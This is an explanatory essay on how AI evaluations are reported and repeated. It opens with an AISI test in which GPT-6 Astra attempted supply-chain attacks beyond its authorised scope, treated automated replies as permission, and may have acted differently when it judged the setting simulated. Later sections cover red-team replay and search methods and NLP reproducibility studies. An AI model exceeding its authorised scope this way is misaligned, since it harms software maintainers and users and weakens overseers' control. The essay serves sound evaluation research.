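On 28 September 2026, AISI published the results of a test prompted by incidents like its own. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models simulated security exercises in which the target was on a private network but the internet seemed reachable. They counted how often a model tried a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people use. GPT-6 Astra tried one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

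The report covers nearly all of the minimum record, and each item narrows what the 29.2% can mean.

| Item | What AISI disclosed | How it limits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A model that oversteps its task, with no human attacker | The rate doesn't measure what criminals could do with the model |
| Access | The model's full written reasoning | Outsiders without this access can't repeat the analysis |
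| Effort | 100 scenarios that a model wrote, five runs of each, at most 200 turns | The scenarios aimed to draw out the behaviour, so they don't represent ordinary work |
| Safeguards | OpenAI's cybersecurity filters were off | The rate isn't the one that customers would see |
| Counting rule | A run counts if the model tries to deliver malicious code | Attempts that the simulated software maintainer blocked also count |
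| Judge | Language models, whose grading people checked | Without error rates, readers can't correct the result |
| Failed attempts | The share of runs that reached each stage | Some runs hit the limit early, so longer runs might give a higher rate |

Souly and colleagues are not entirely clear about whether the overall rate of 29.2% includes the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of bounds in early testing. They set those ten aside and used the other 90 to measure its behaviour more broadly. The ambiguity hardly matters, since Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs on the ten, so including or excluding them would change the overall rate by only two or three points.

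The wording of the instructions matters much more. The standard version listed which parts of the network were in scope. When Souly and colleagues added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", attacks on the ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Help Net Security's headline, that Astra attacked "despite being told not to", best fits those 4 runs. A reader who combines the headline with the 29.2% will think the model defied an explicit ban far more often than it did.

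The test also had no person to answer Astra's questions. In 82% of runs on the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific and always received the automated reply "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". It treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs. A human supervisor might have refused, so the test is better evidence about agents that work unattended than about agents that can ask a person.

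Chance doesn't explain the 23-point gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, leaving only 100 independent results per model, the margin of error on the gap would be about 10 points. But the models may have responded differently to the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study with a similar test, found that Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model attacks more readily when it treats the situation as simulated, some of the gap reflects how well each model detects a simulation.

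Souly and colleagues argue that the behaviour is still serious because the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real. They add that Astra's claims about the simulation may have been excuses rather than the cause of the attacks, since some of the claims were wrong. For example, it called a string fake for having 63 characters when it had 64. Both points are reasonable, but 29.2% is still not an estimate of how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

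A low rate on such a test has the opposite problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Those models may be either safer or better at recognising the test.

The result therefore supports roughly this claim: when GPT-6 Astra ran with its safeguards off and no one to consult, in simulated exercises designed to tempt it, it attempted an attack outside its task in about 29% of runs, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

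### Reading two system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and safeguards. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, which seems to contradict AISI. Part of its evidence is a simulation using the company's own programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol.

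If both models did the same tasks and the flags were independent, Astra's rate was between about 31% and 70% of Sol's, so this difference is also unlikely to be chance. The two findings are compatible because a model can misbehave less often in general and still be worse in rare situations that provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI estimated how often misbehaviour occurs in its staff's ordinary work, while AISI estimated how often one kind of misbehaviour occurs in situations chosen to provoke it.

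The total also doesn't show how the kind of misbehaviour changed. Socket reports that Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. A company that gives an agent access to its servers may care more about that category than about the total.

Results also depend on the version of the test. OpenAI's card includes results from AISI, but Souly and colleagues explain that these came from an earlier version of their evaluation, with a less realistic simulation. Different figures in the card and in AISI's report therefore don't necessarily mean that the model changed in between.

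The second card, Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4, includes a trial of whether the model helped people plan the acquisition of biological weapons. The trial had only 8 to 10 people per condition, and the reported gain for Claude Opus 4 was 2.53 times. McCaslin and colleagues cite the trial as the kind of test that can be very informative, but less so if outsiders can't scrutinise the method.

To interpret that ratio, a reader needs two items from the minimum record: the underlying rates and the number of people who dropped out. The ratio could reflect a rise from 10% to 25% or from 35% to 89%, and the second would be far more alarming. Dropout matters more than usual here because two people who quit would be at least a fifth of their group.

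### Reasons to withhold details

Developers leave things out of reports for three main reasons. The first is misuse, since someone could learn to build a weapon from the questions and answers in a test of weapons knowledge. Even the news that a safeguard is weak can attract attackers. The second is test leakage. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then rise without any gain in ability. The third is commercial secrecy about, for example, prompts and training methods.

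Misuse and leakage are good reasons to hide test questions, model answers and working attacks. STREAM allows for this by asking for only one example question, with the dangerous parts blacked out, and a note on how typical it is. In one of STREAM's sample answers, the developer hides the pathogen and the procedure but states that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

Commercial secrecy is harder to assess, because only the company knows what it is protecting. But most of the minimum record is counts and conditions. Publishing the number of participants who dropped out, the number of tries per goal or the judge's error rate helps an attacker very little and reveals few trade secrets. The main exception is evidence that an attack was easy, which a developer may reasonably withhold until it has fixed the weakness.

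Delaying disclosure can therefore resolve part of the conflict. In July 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent and found two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) later outlined how CAISI had combined the flaws with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time.

Under tiered disclosure, the public gets a summary and a few independent people get everything, including details that can never be public. McCaslin and colleagues don't penalise a developer for omitting sensitive information if the developer gives it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in the report.

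AISI used several tiers of access to the transcripts when it investigated Mythos 5's part in the July incident. A small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive information removed. AISI also shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review. The outside review matters because neither AISI nor Anthropic was neutral, since the incident happened in AISI's test and involved Anthropic's model.

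Tiered disclosure reduces what the public has to take on trust, though it doesn't let everyone check a claim. The outside body's statement adds little if it says only that an expert has reviewed the evidence. It is most useful if it covers what the reviewers saw, what they asked for and didn't get, and whether they were free to disagree in public.

### What developers have to disclose

Legal disclosure duties also differ by audience. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including the model's evaluations. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. But they have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks,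 so a regulator may be able to check a result that the public can't.

California's law on frontier AI, passed in September 2025, puts more emphasis on publication. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require an outside audit, and a summary can leave out most of the minimum record.

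Much outside testing still depends on voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI, for example, describes its arrangements with CAISI and AISI as voluntary. This gives a company some power over its evaluators, because it could refuse them access next time. AISI's report on Astra shows that evaluators in this position can still publish unwelcome results. It also shows that voluntary access can be deep, since AISI got the model's full reasoning and could turn off the safeguards.

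Evaluators embedded in a company could check still more, including tests the company never mentions in a system card. But access doesn't necessarily include the right to publish, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report on its progress showed. An agreement to embed evaluators should specify who decides what they may publish, and let them say publicly when the company has removed something that supports or weakens their conclusion.

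## What happens when evaluations are repeated

A full report lets other researchers check a result by repeating the work in one of three ways. Suppose ten physicians judged 90% of the medical chatbot's answers safe. In a reanalysis, researchers redo the calculations on the original data, so they would recompute the 90% from the saved ratings. In a rerun, they follow the original protocol with new people, so they would give the same answers and instructions to ten other physicians. With a new design, they study the same question in a different way, and might record what patients do after talking to the chatbot.

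| Test | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Reanalysis | The data, code or report contains a mistake, or the result depends on how one analyses the data |
| Rerun | The result depended on who took part, on luck, or on a condition that nobody wrote down |
| New design | The finding holds only for the original set-up, or the new study measures something else |

A matching result can also mislead. Dhar and colleagues note that software bugs can persist even when results reproduce, since rerunning the original code repeats its errors. A rerun can likewise repeat a bias that both groups of raters share. Agreement between two different designs is more convincing because they are less likely to go wrong in the same way. BlackboxNLP (2026), a workshop on the inner workings of language models, now invites researchers to check published findings on other datasets, languages and settings.

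Researchers use the names for these tests inconsistently. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, found conflicting definitions of "reproducible" and "replicable", and one professional body had swapped its definitions of the two. It is safer to look at what a study kept the same than at the term used for it.

Researchers also need to say whether they are trying to reproduce a value, a finding or a conclusion, because any one of these can fail to reproduce while the others hold. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses this distinction. For example, a chatbot's score of 4.2 is a value, its lead over another chatbot is a finding, and the claim that its training method produces safer advice is a conclusion.

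Repeating an evaluation seldom produces exactly the same score, even when researchers try to keep the system and the evaluation the same. In a review, Belz, Shimorina and colleagues compared 513 pairs of original and repeated scores, and only 77 pairs (15%) were identical. Of the other 436 repeated scores, 59% were worse than the original. They say the reason is unclear, but publishing the best of several attempts would produce this pattern, just as it inflates leaderboard scores.

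### Missing information and hidden mistakes

The most thorough attempt to repeat evaluations with people comes from natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and tests programs for handling text. In the ReproHum project, Anya Belz, one of the creators of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, and her colleagues planned for partner laboratories to rerun published rating studies. They wanted to learn which features of a study make its results easier to reproduce. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that few studies were still suitable for rerunning after the preparation.

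| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Papers from 2018 to 2022 that matched a search | 177 papers |
| Papers with a suitable rating study | 116 papers |
| Papers whose authors replied to emails | 45 papers |
| Papers whose authors supplied enough information to continue | 20 papers, with 28 experiments |
| Experiments with all the required details | 20 experiments |
| Experiments chosen for reruns | 6 experiments |
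| Chosen experiments with no known flaws | 1 experiment |

Some of these cuts were unrelated to quality. Most of the papers removed at the start did not report a new rating study, and the team picked the final six to cover a mix of features. The important losses came from missing information. Of the 116 papers, 59 did not make clear how many people took part, and 37 did not make clear what kind of people they were. In some cases, the team could not establish which outputs the participants had rated, even after a long exchange with the authors. Authors who replied but couldn't help usually explained that they had left their position, often as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files.

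Preparing the reruns also exposed mistakes in the original studies. Some papers reported wrong figures, which made systems look better or worse than they were. In one experiment, a programming error meant that participants did not see the items in the random order the researchers had intended. In another, researchers gave attention checks to only some participants and stopped those who failed from continuing, but kept the work they had already done. One team combined ratings by using those of a preferred participant instead of taking an average.

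The count of flawed experiments later rose to include every experiment selected for repetition, according to Thomson, Reiter and Belz in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*. The flaws included one kind of coding error in which researchers loaded the wrong system's outputs. Careful reading of the files was enough to reveal all of these flaws without new participants, so a reanalysis should normally come before a rerun, which costs much more.

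Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that outsiders could repeat about 5% of human evaluations in NLP from public information, and about 20% with help from the original authors. To check the 5% figure, they drew 20 more papers at random and found the outputs and the rating form for one of them. That check alone is compatible with a true share anywhere from below 1% to about 25%. Their larger set of 116 papers is better evidence and also suggests that the share is very low.

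The estimate covers papers published before mid-2022, and reporting may have improved since. It also counts a study as unrepeatable if a rerun would cost over $2,000 in payments to raters, follow people over time or need specialists such as doctors. Only 15 of the original 177 papers failed on these criteria, so they were a minor obstacle in this sample. They would be a much bigger obstacle to repeating physicians' ratings of medical advice or an eight-week laboratory trial.

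These problems led ReproHum's researchers to change their plan. They decided to correct and standardise each experiment, have it run twice, and compare the two new results with each other. This avoids repeating known mistakes and tests the rating method more fairly. However, it no longer directly tests the published result, since the corrections could explain a large difference from the original.

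### Measuring how close two results are

ReproHum and related projects measure closeness with a coefficient of variation, the spread of several scores as a percentage of their average. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, took the approach from metrology, the science of measurement. The version for small numbers of studies is

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m

Here n is the number of studies, m is the mean of their scores, and s* is the standard deviation, adjusted upwards because the spread of a few scores tends to be smaller than the true spread. The term in brackets is a further correction for small samples. A CV* of 0 means the scores are identical.

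Suppose a chatbot scores 60 out of 100 for helpfulness in the original study and 50 in a rerun. The mean is 55. The ordinary standard deviation of the two scores is 10/√2, or 7.07, and dividing by 0.798 to adjust for having only two scores gives 8.86. Dividing that by the mean gives 0.161, and multiplying by 1 + 1/8 gives 0.181, so CV* is 18.1. For two studies, CV* is always very nearly the gap between the scores as a percentage of their mean (about 99.7 times the gap divided by the mean).

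Because the formula divides by the mean, CV* depends on the scale used. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time in one study and 4% in another, CV* is about 66. If researchers report the same results as failure rates, 98% and 96%, CV* is about 2. A scale that starts at 1 also makes scores look closer than they are, so researchers should subtract 1 from every score before calculating CV*.

CV* also has no value that counts as good in general, so Belz suggests first repeating a measurement under conditions as similar as possible, then changing one condition and seeing how much CV* grows. Without the first step, researchers can't tell whether a CV* of 18 comes from the new raters or from variation they would have seen anyway. Most reproductions consist of one original and one repeat, so they lack this baseline.

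### What happened in the reruns

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments*, Belz and colleagues collected results from reproductions done for three organised events between 2020 and 2022. The closest match, with a CV* of about 6, came from a simple task in which people chose between two labels. Most other values were between 12 and 39. None of the five reproductions that compared system rankings found the same ranking on every measure, though the rankings matched on three individual measures.

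The clearest failure came when Cooper and Shardlow repeated a study by Nisioi and colleagues of programs that simplify text. The ranking of the systems reversed for both grammar and preservation of meaning. However, the repeat used five raters instead of three and different rating scales, so it was partly a new design. The correlations of exactly −1 between the two studies also suggest that only two systems were compared. If those two were nearly equal, their ranking could easily reverse by chance.

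Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated part of a study of explanations for fact-checking verdicts, and their results supported the original. The reproduction was part of the 2024 round of ReproNLP, a series in which teams repeat published evaluations. Three doctoral students ranked three explanations of each of 40 verdicts by how well they covered the important points, with ties allowed. A person had written one explanation, and two models had produced the others. One model had learned to explain and judge claims at the same time, while the other had learned to explain separately.

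Loakman and Lin also reanalysed the original ratings for just these 40 verdicts, so the comparison with their new raters would be fair. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better.

| Ratings | Human-written | Joint training | Separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Original, same 40 verdicts | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.88 |
| New raters | 1.58 | 1.83 | 2.03 |

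The order is the same in all three rows. Loakman and Lin give CV* values of 6.5 to 8.5 against the published figures, but these are based on average ranks, which start at 1 rather than 0. Subtracting 1 from each average raises the values to about 15 to 20. The match is still encouraging, though each study had only three raters and the repeat covered only one of the original measures. One of the three new raters preferred the jointly trained model's explanations to the human-written ones.

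The table also shows that a ranking can stay the same when the scores change. The new raters gave all three explanations worse average ranks, probably because they gave fewer ties, and frequent ties for first place produce lower (better) average ranks for everything. But the shift was similar for each explanation, so the gap between the two models hardly changed, from 0.21 to 0.20. Similarly, a stricter panel can lower every system's score without changing which one is ahead.

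A ranking is more likely to change when systems are close together or when raters prefer different systems. Among the reproductions that Belz and colleagues collected, the order of systems stayed the same on one measure of translation errors even though the scores varied widely, with a CV* of almost 39. The order changed on a measure of simplicity whose scores varied much less, with a CV* of only 9. Reports of a repeated evaluation should therefore give both the change in scores and the change in order.

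### A conclusion that held while a number collapsed

ReproHum also produced a much less reassuring result. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (Plátek, Lango and Dušek, 2023) repeated a test of a program that looks for mistakes in machine translation. The program flags phrases that a translation seems to have left out or added, and in the original test two German speakers judged whether it was right. The repeat used the same translations, instructions and interface with two new raters.

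In the original study, raters confirmed 36.3% of the omissions that the program had flagged. In the rerun, they confirmed 14.2%. For additions, the figures were 2.3% and 1.95%. The program was better at detecting omissions than additions in both studies, so the broad finding held. But the gap between the two shrank from 34 percentage points to about 12, and anyone relying on the 36.3% would have greatly overestimated how many flagged omissions raters would confirm in the rerun.

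About 16 of the 22 points of the fall come from one category in the raters' more detailed answers, translations judged wrong because they left out something redundant. The original pair used this category 107 times and the new pair only 7 times, more often accepting such translations as correct. The two pairs therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about whether leaving out something redundant is a mistake, which the instructions had not made clear enough. The new raters also came from Germany instead of Switzerland, and one did not study languages or computing, but two people per study are too few to tell whether these differences mattered.

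Plátek and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 32.6% to 40.2% for the original figure, far above the rerun's result. The interval accounts for the limited number of phrases but not for the use of only two raters. Agreement between the original raters was also little indication that a rerun would differ. Kappa for whether a translation was correct was 0.53 for the original pair and 0.60 for the new pair, so the raters within each pair agreed moderately well even though the two pairs reached very different totals.

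Reproductions also need checking. The formula for CV* gives about 87 for the two omission figures, but Plátek and colleagues report a much lower value, apparently because they did not divide by the mean.

In the same rerun, Plátek and colleagues found a bug in the original analysis script, which kept only the last flagged phrase in each sentence. Fixing it added 54 judgements to the original data, less than 4% of the total, and barely changed the results. If they had run the script without reading it, they would have reproduced the bug.

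### Why red teaming is harder to repeat

A red team that repeats an exercise faces all these problems, and its target may also have changed. Belz illustrates the general difficulty with a fragment of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. It weighed 92 grams in 1991 and between 87.2 and 88.1 grams in later weighings, mainly because conservators had cleaned off dirt and corrosion in between. The museum recorded the cleaning, but a company may change its chatbot without telling outside testers, who then can't distinguish an error in the original result from a change in the system. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the weaknesses that NLP researchers admit in their own papers, quotes a team that used GPT-4 and warned of this problem.

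If the developer has retired the model, outside researchers can't rerun the evaluation. They can still reanalyse saved conversations, as SecureBio and RAND did with the transcripts of the laboratory trial, but they can't find out what the model would have done on another try. New safeguards can also change the result of a rerun, since an attack that used to work may now fail only because a filter catches the request before the model responds.

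Red teams also have good reasons to withhold prompts that work. Without those prompts, another team that wants to repeat the evaluation has to write its own, which makes it a different study. If the new prompts fail, the original claim may have been exaggerated, or the second team may have been less skilled. An independent body with confidential access to the original prompts could settle the question.

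Changing the judge creates a similar ambiguity, but saved answers can resolve it. Suppose the first team reported a success rate of 30%, and a second team using its own judge finds 18%. The second team can check this by running its judge on the first team's saved answers. If the result is again about 18%, the change of judge probably explains the gap. If it is 30%, the two judges give the same total, and the gap more likely comes from the model, its safeguards or the attacks.

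Random variation in a model's answers can make an ineffective fix look successful. Suppose a team sends 200 different prompts once each, and each has a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer. About 40 succeed. The developer changes the system in a way that makes no difference, and the team sends those 40 prompts again. Only about 8 succeed, so the fix seems to have stopped 80% of the attacks. Sending the 40 prompts to the old version again would reveal the mistake, because only about 8 would succeed there too.

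### Replaying an attack and searching for a new one

Testing a fix requires two exercises. One is to replay a recorded attack by sending the same messages to the changed system. The other is to repeat the search, which means giving people the same goals, time and access as before and letting them look for attacks that work now.

Replaying recorded attacks takes little effort and shows whether the developer has dealt with a known problem. But a system can pass by learning to refuse messages that resemble the recorded ones. Suppose a red team achieved 40 of 50 harmful goals before a fix. After the fix, replaying the successful messages several times each achieves only 2, but the team achieves 30 when it searches again for the same number of hours. The fix blocked almost all of the original attacks but made finding new ones only a little harder. A developer that reported only the replay result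 would greatly overstate its progress.

Long conversations are especially hard to replay. The attacker's fifth message responded to the old system's fourth answer. If the new system answers differently, the recorded message makes no sense and the attack fails, whereas a person would have adapted the message.

Replay also makes comparisons between models unfair. If a team develops its attacks against one model and then sends them to another, only the first model faces attacks shaped around its own weaknesses. A lower success rate on the second model is therefore weak evidence that it is safer. The team should spend the same amount of time searching for attacks against each model.

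Repeated searches are hard to compare because the searchers change. People who took part before have learned from the experience, and new recruits may be more or less able. If a second search finds less than the first, the developer needs some evidence that the second team was as capable. If the old version is still available, the developer can have the second team attack it too.

Published success rates have sometimes held up and sometimes shrunk when other researchers tried to repeat them. The rerun behind the best-of-392 example confirmed an effect over many tries but found almost none on a single try. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested did much worse when fewer answers were allowed. In both cases the original numbers may have been correct for the conditions tested, but the broader claim that people drew from them did not hold more generally.

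### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep using the same version of everything involved. For ordinary software, researchers can store a program together with the exact versions of the other software it needs. Belz describes an essay-grading program with a published score of 0.726 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another researcher got 0.680 when he ran the same code on his own computer, and 0.722 when he ran it in a stored package of this kind. The rating interface that Plátek and colleagues needed no longer worked with current software, so they could run their study only because the original researchers had kept such a package.

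For an evaluation of a commercial chatbot to be repeatable, the developer has to preserve the system prompt, filters and settings as well as the model. Developers could keep old versions available to approved testers after withdrawing them from the public, which would also let red teams check whether a fix had any effect.

When a version is no longer available, full logs are the best substitute. Besides the items in the minimum record, they should contain every conversation in full and each judge's decision on it. Loakman and Lin could make a fair comparison only because they had the original individual ratings, which let them pick out the same 40 verdicts. They could not have done this with an average rank.

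Repeating an evaluation shows how much the result varies when no one has deliberately changed anything. For a study with people, this requires more than one panel of raters, because running the model again doesn't show how other people would judge it. For red teaming, it requires trying each attack several times and, if the budget allows, running more than one independent search for attacks.

Held-back test sets help detect fixes that only block the recorded attacks. A red team can give the developer half of its successful attacks and keep the rest secret until the fix is ready. It should divide them by technique, because a random split would put near-copies of the same attack in both halves. If the fixed system blocks 95% of the attacks the developer has seen but only 60% of the secret ones, the fix is narrower than it looks. The secret half loses its value once its results have guided another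 fix. Dhar and colleagues list this kind of reuse among the long-known ways researchers fit a system to a test.

Independent teams are more likely to notice what the original team took for granted. In a study by Mieskes and colleagues, cited in a 2021 review by Belz and colleagues, researchers failed to reach the same conclusions in 24.9% of attempts to reproduce their own results and 56.7% of attempts to reproduce another team's. Poor documentation, rather than flaws in the original findings, probably explains part of this gap, because people who repeat their own work remember details they never wrote down.

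That makes it hard to decide whether to contact the original authors. Loakman and Lin never did, and the ReproHum organisers passed on the materials and clarifications. This leaves a record of what an outsider needed and stops the original team from steering the repeat. Plátek and colleagues, with the organisers' permission, asked for help when the interface would not run. Without help they would have had no result, so a sensible rule is to allow questions and publish them with the answers.
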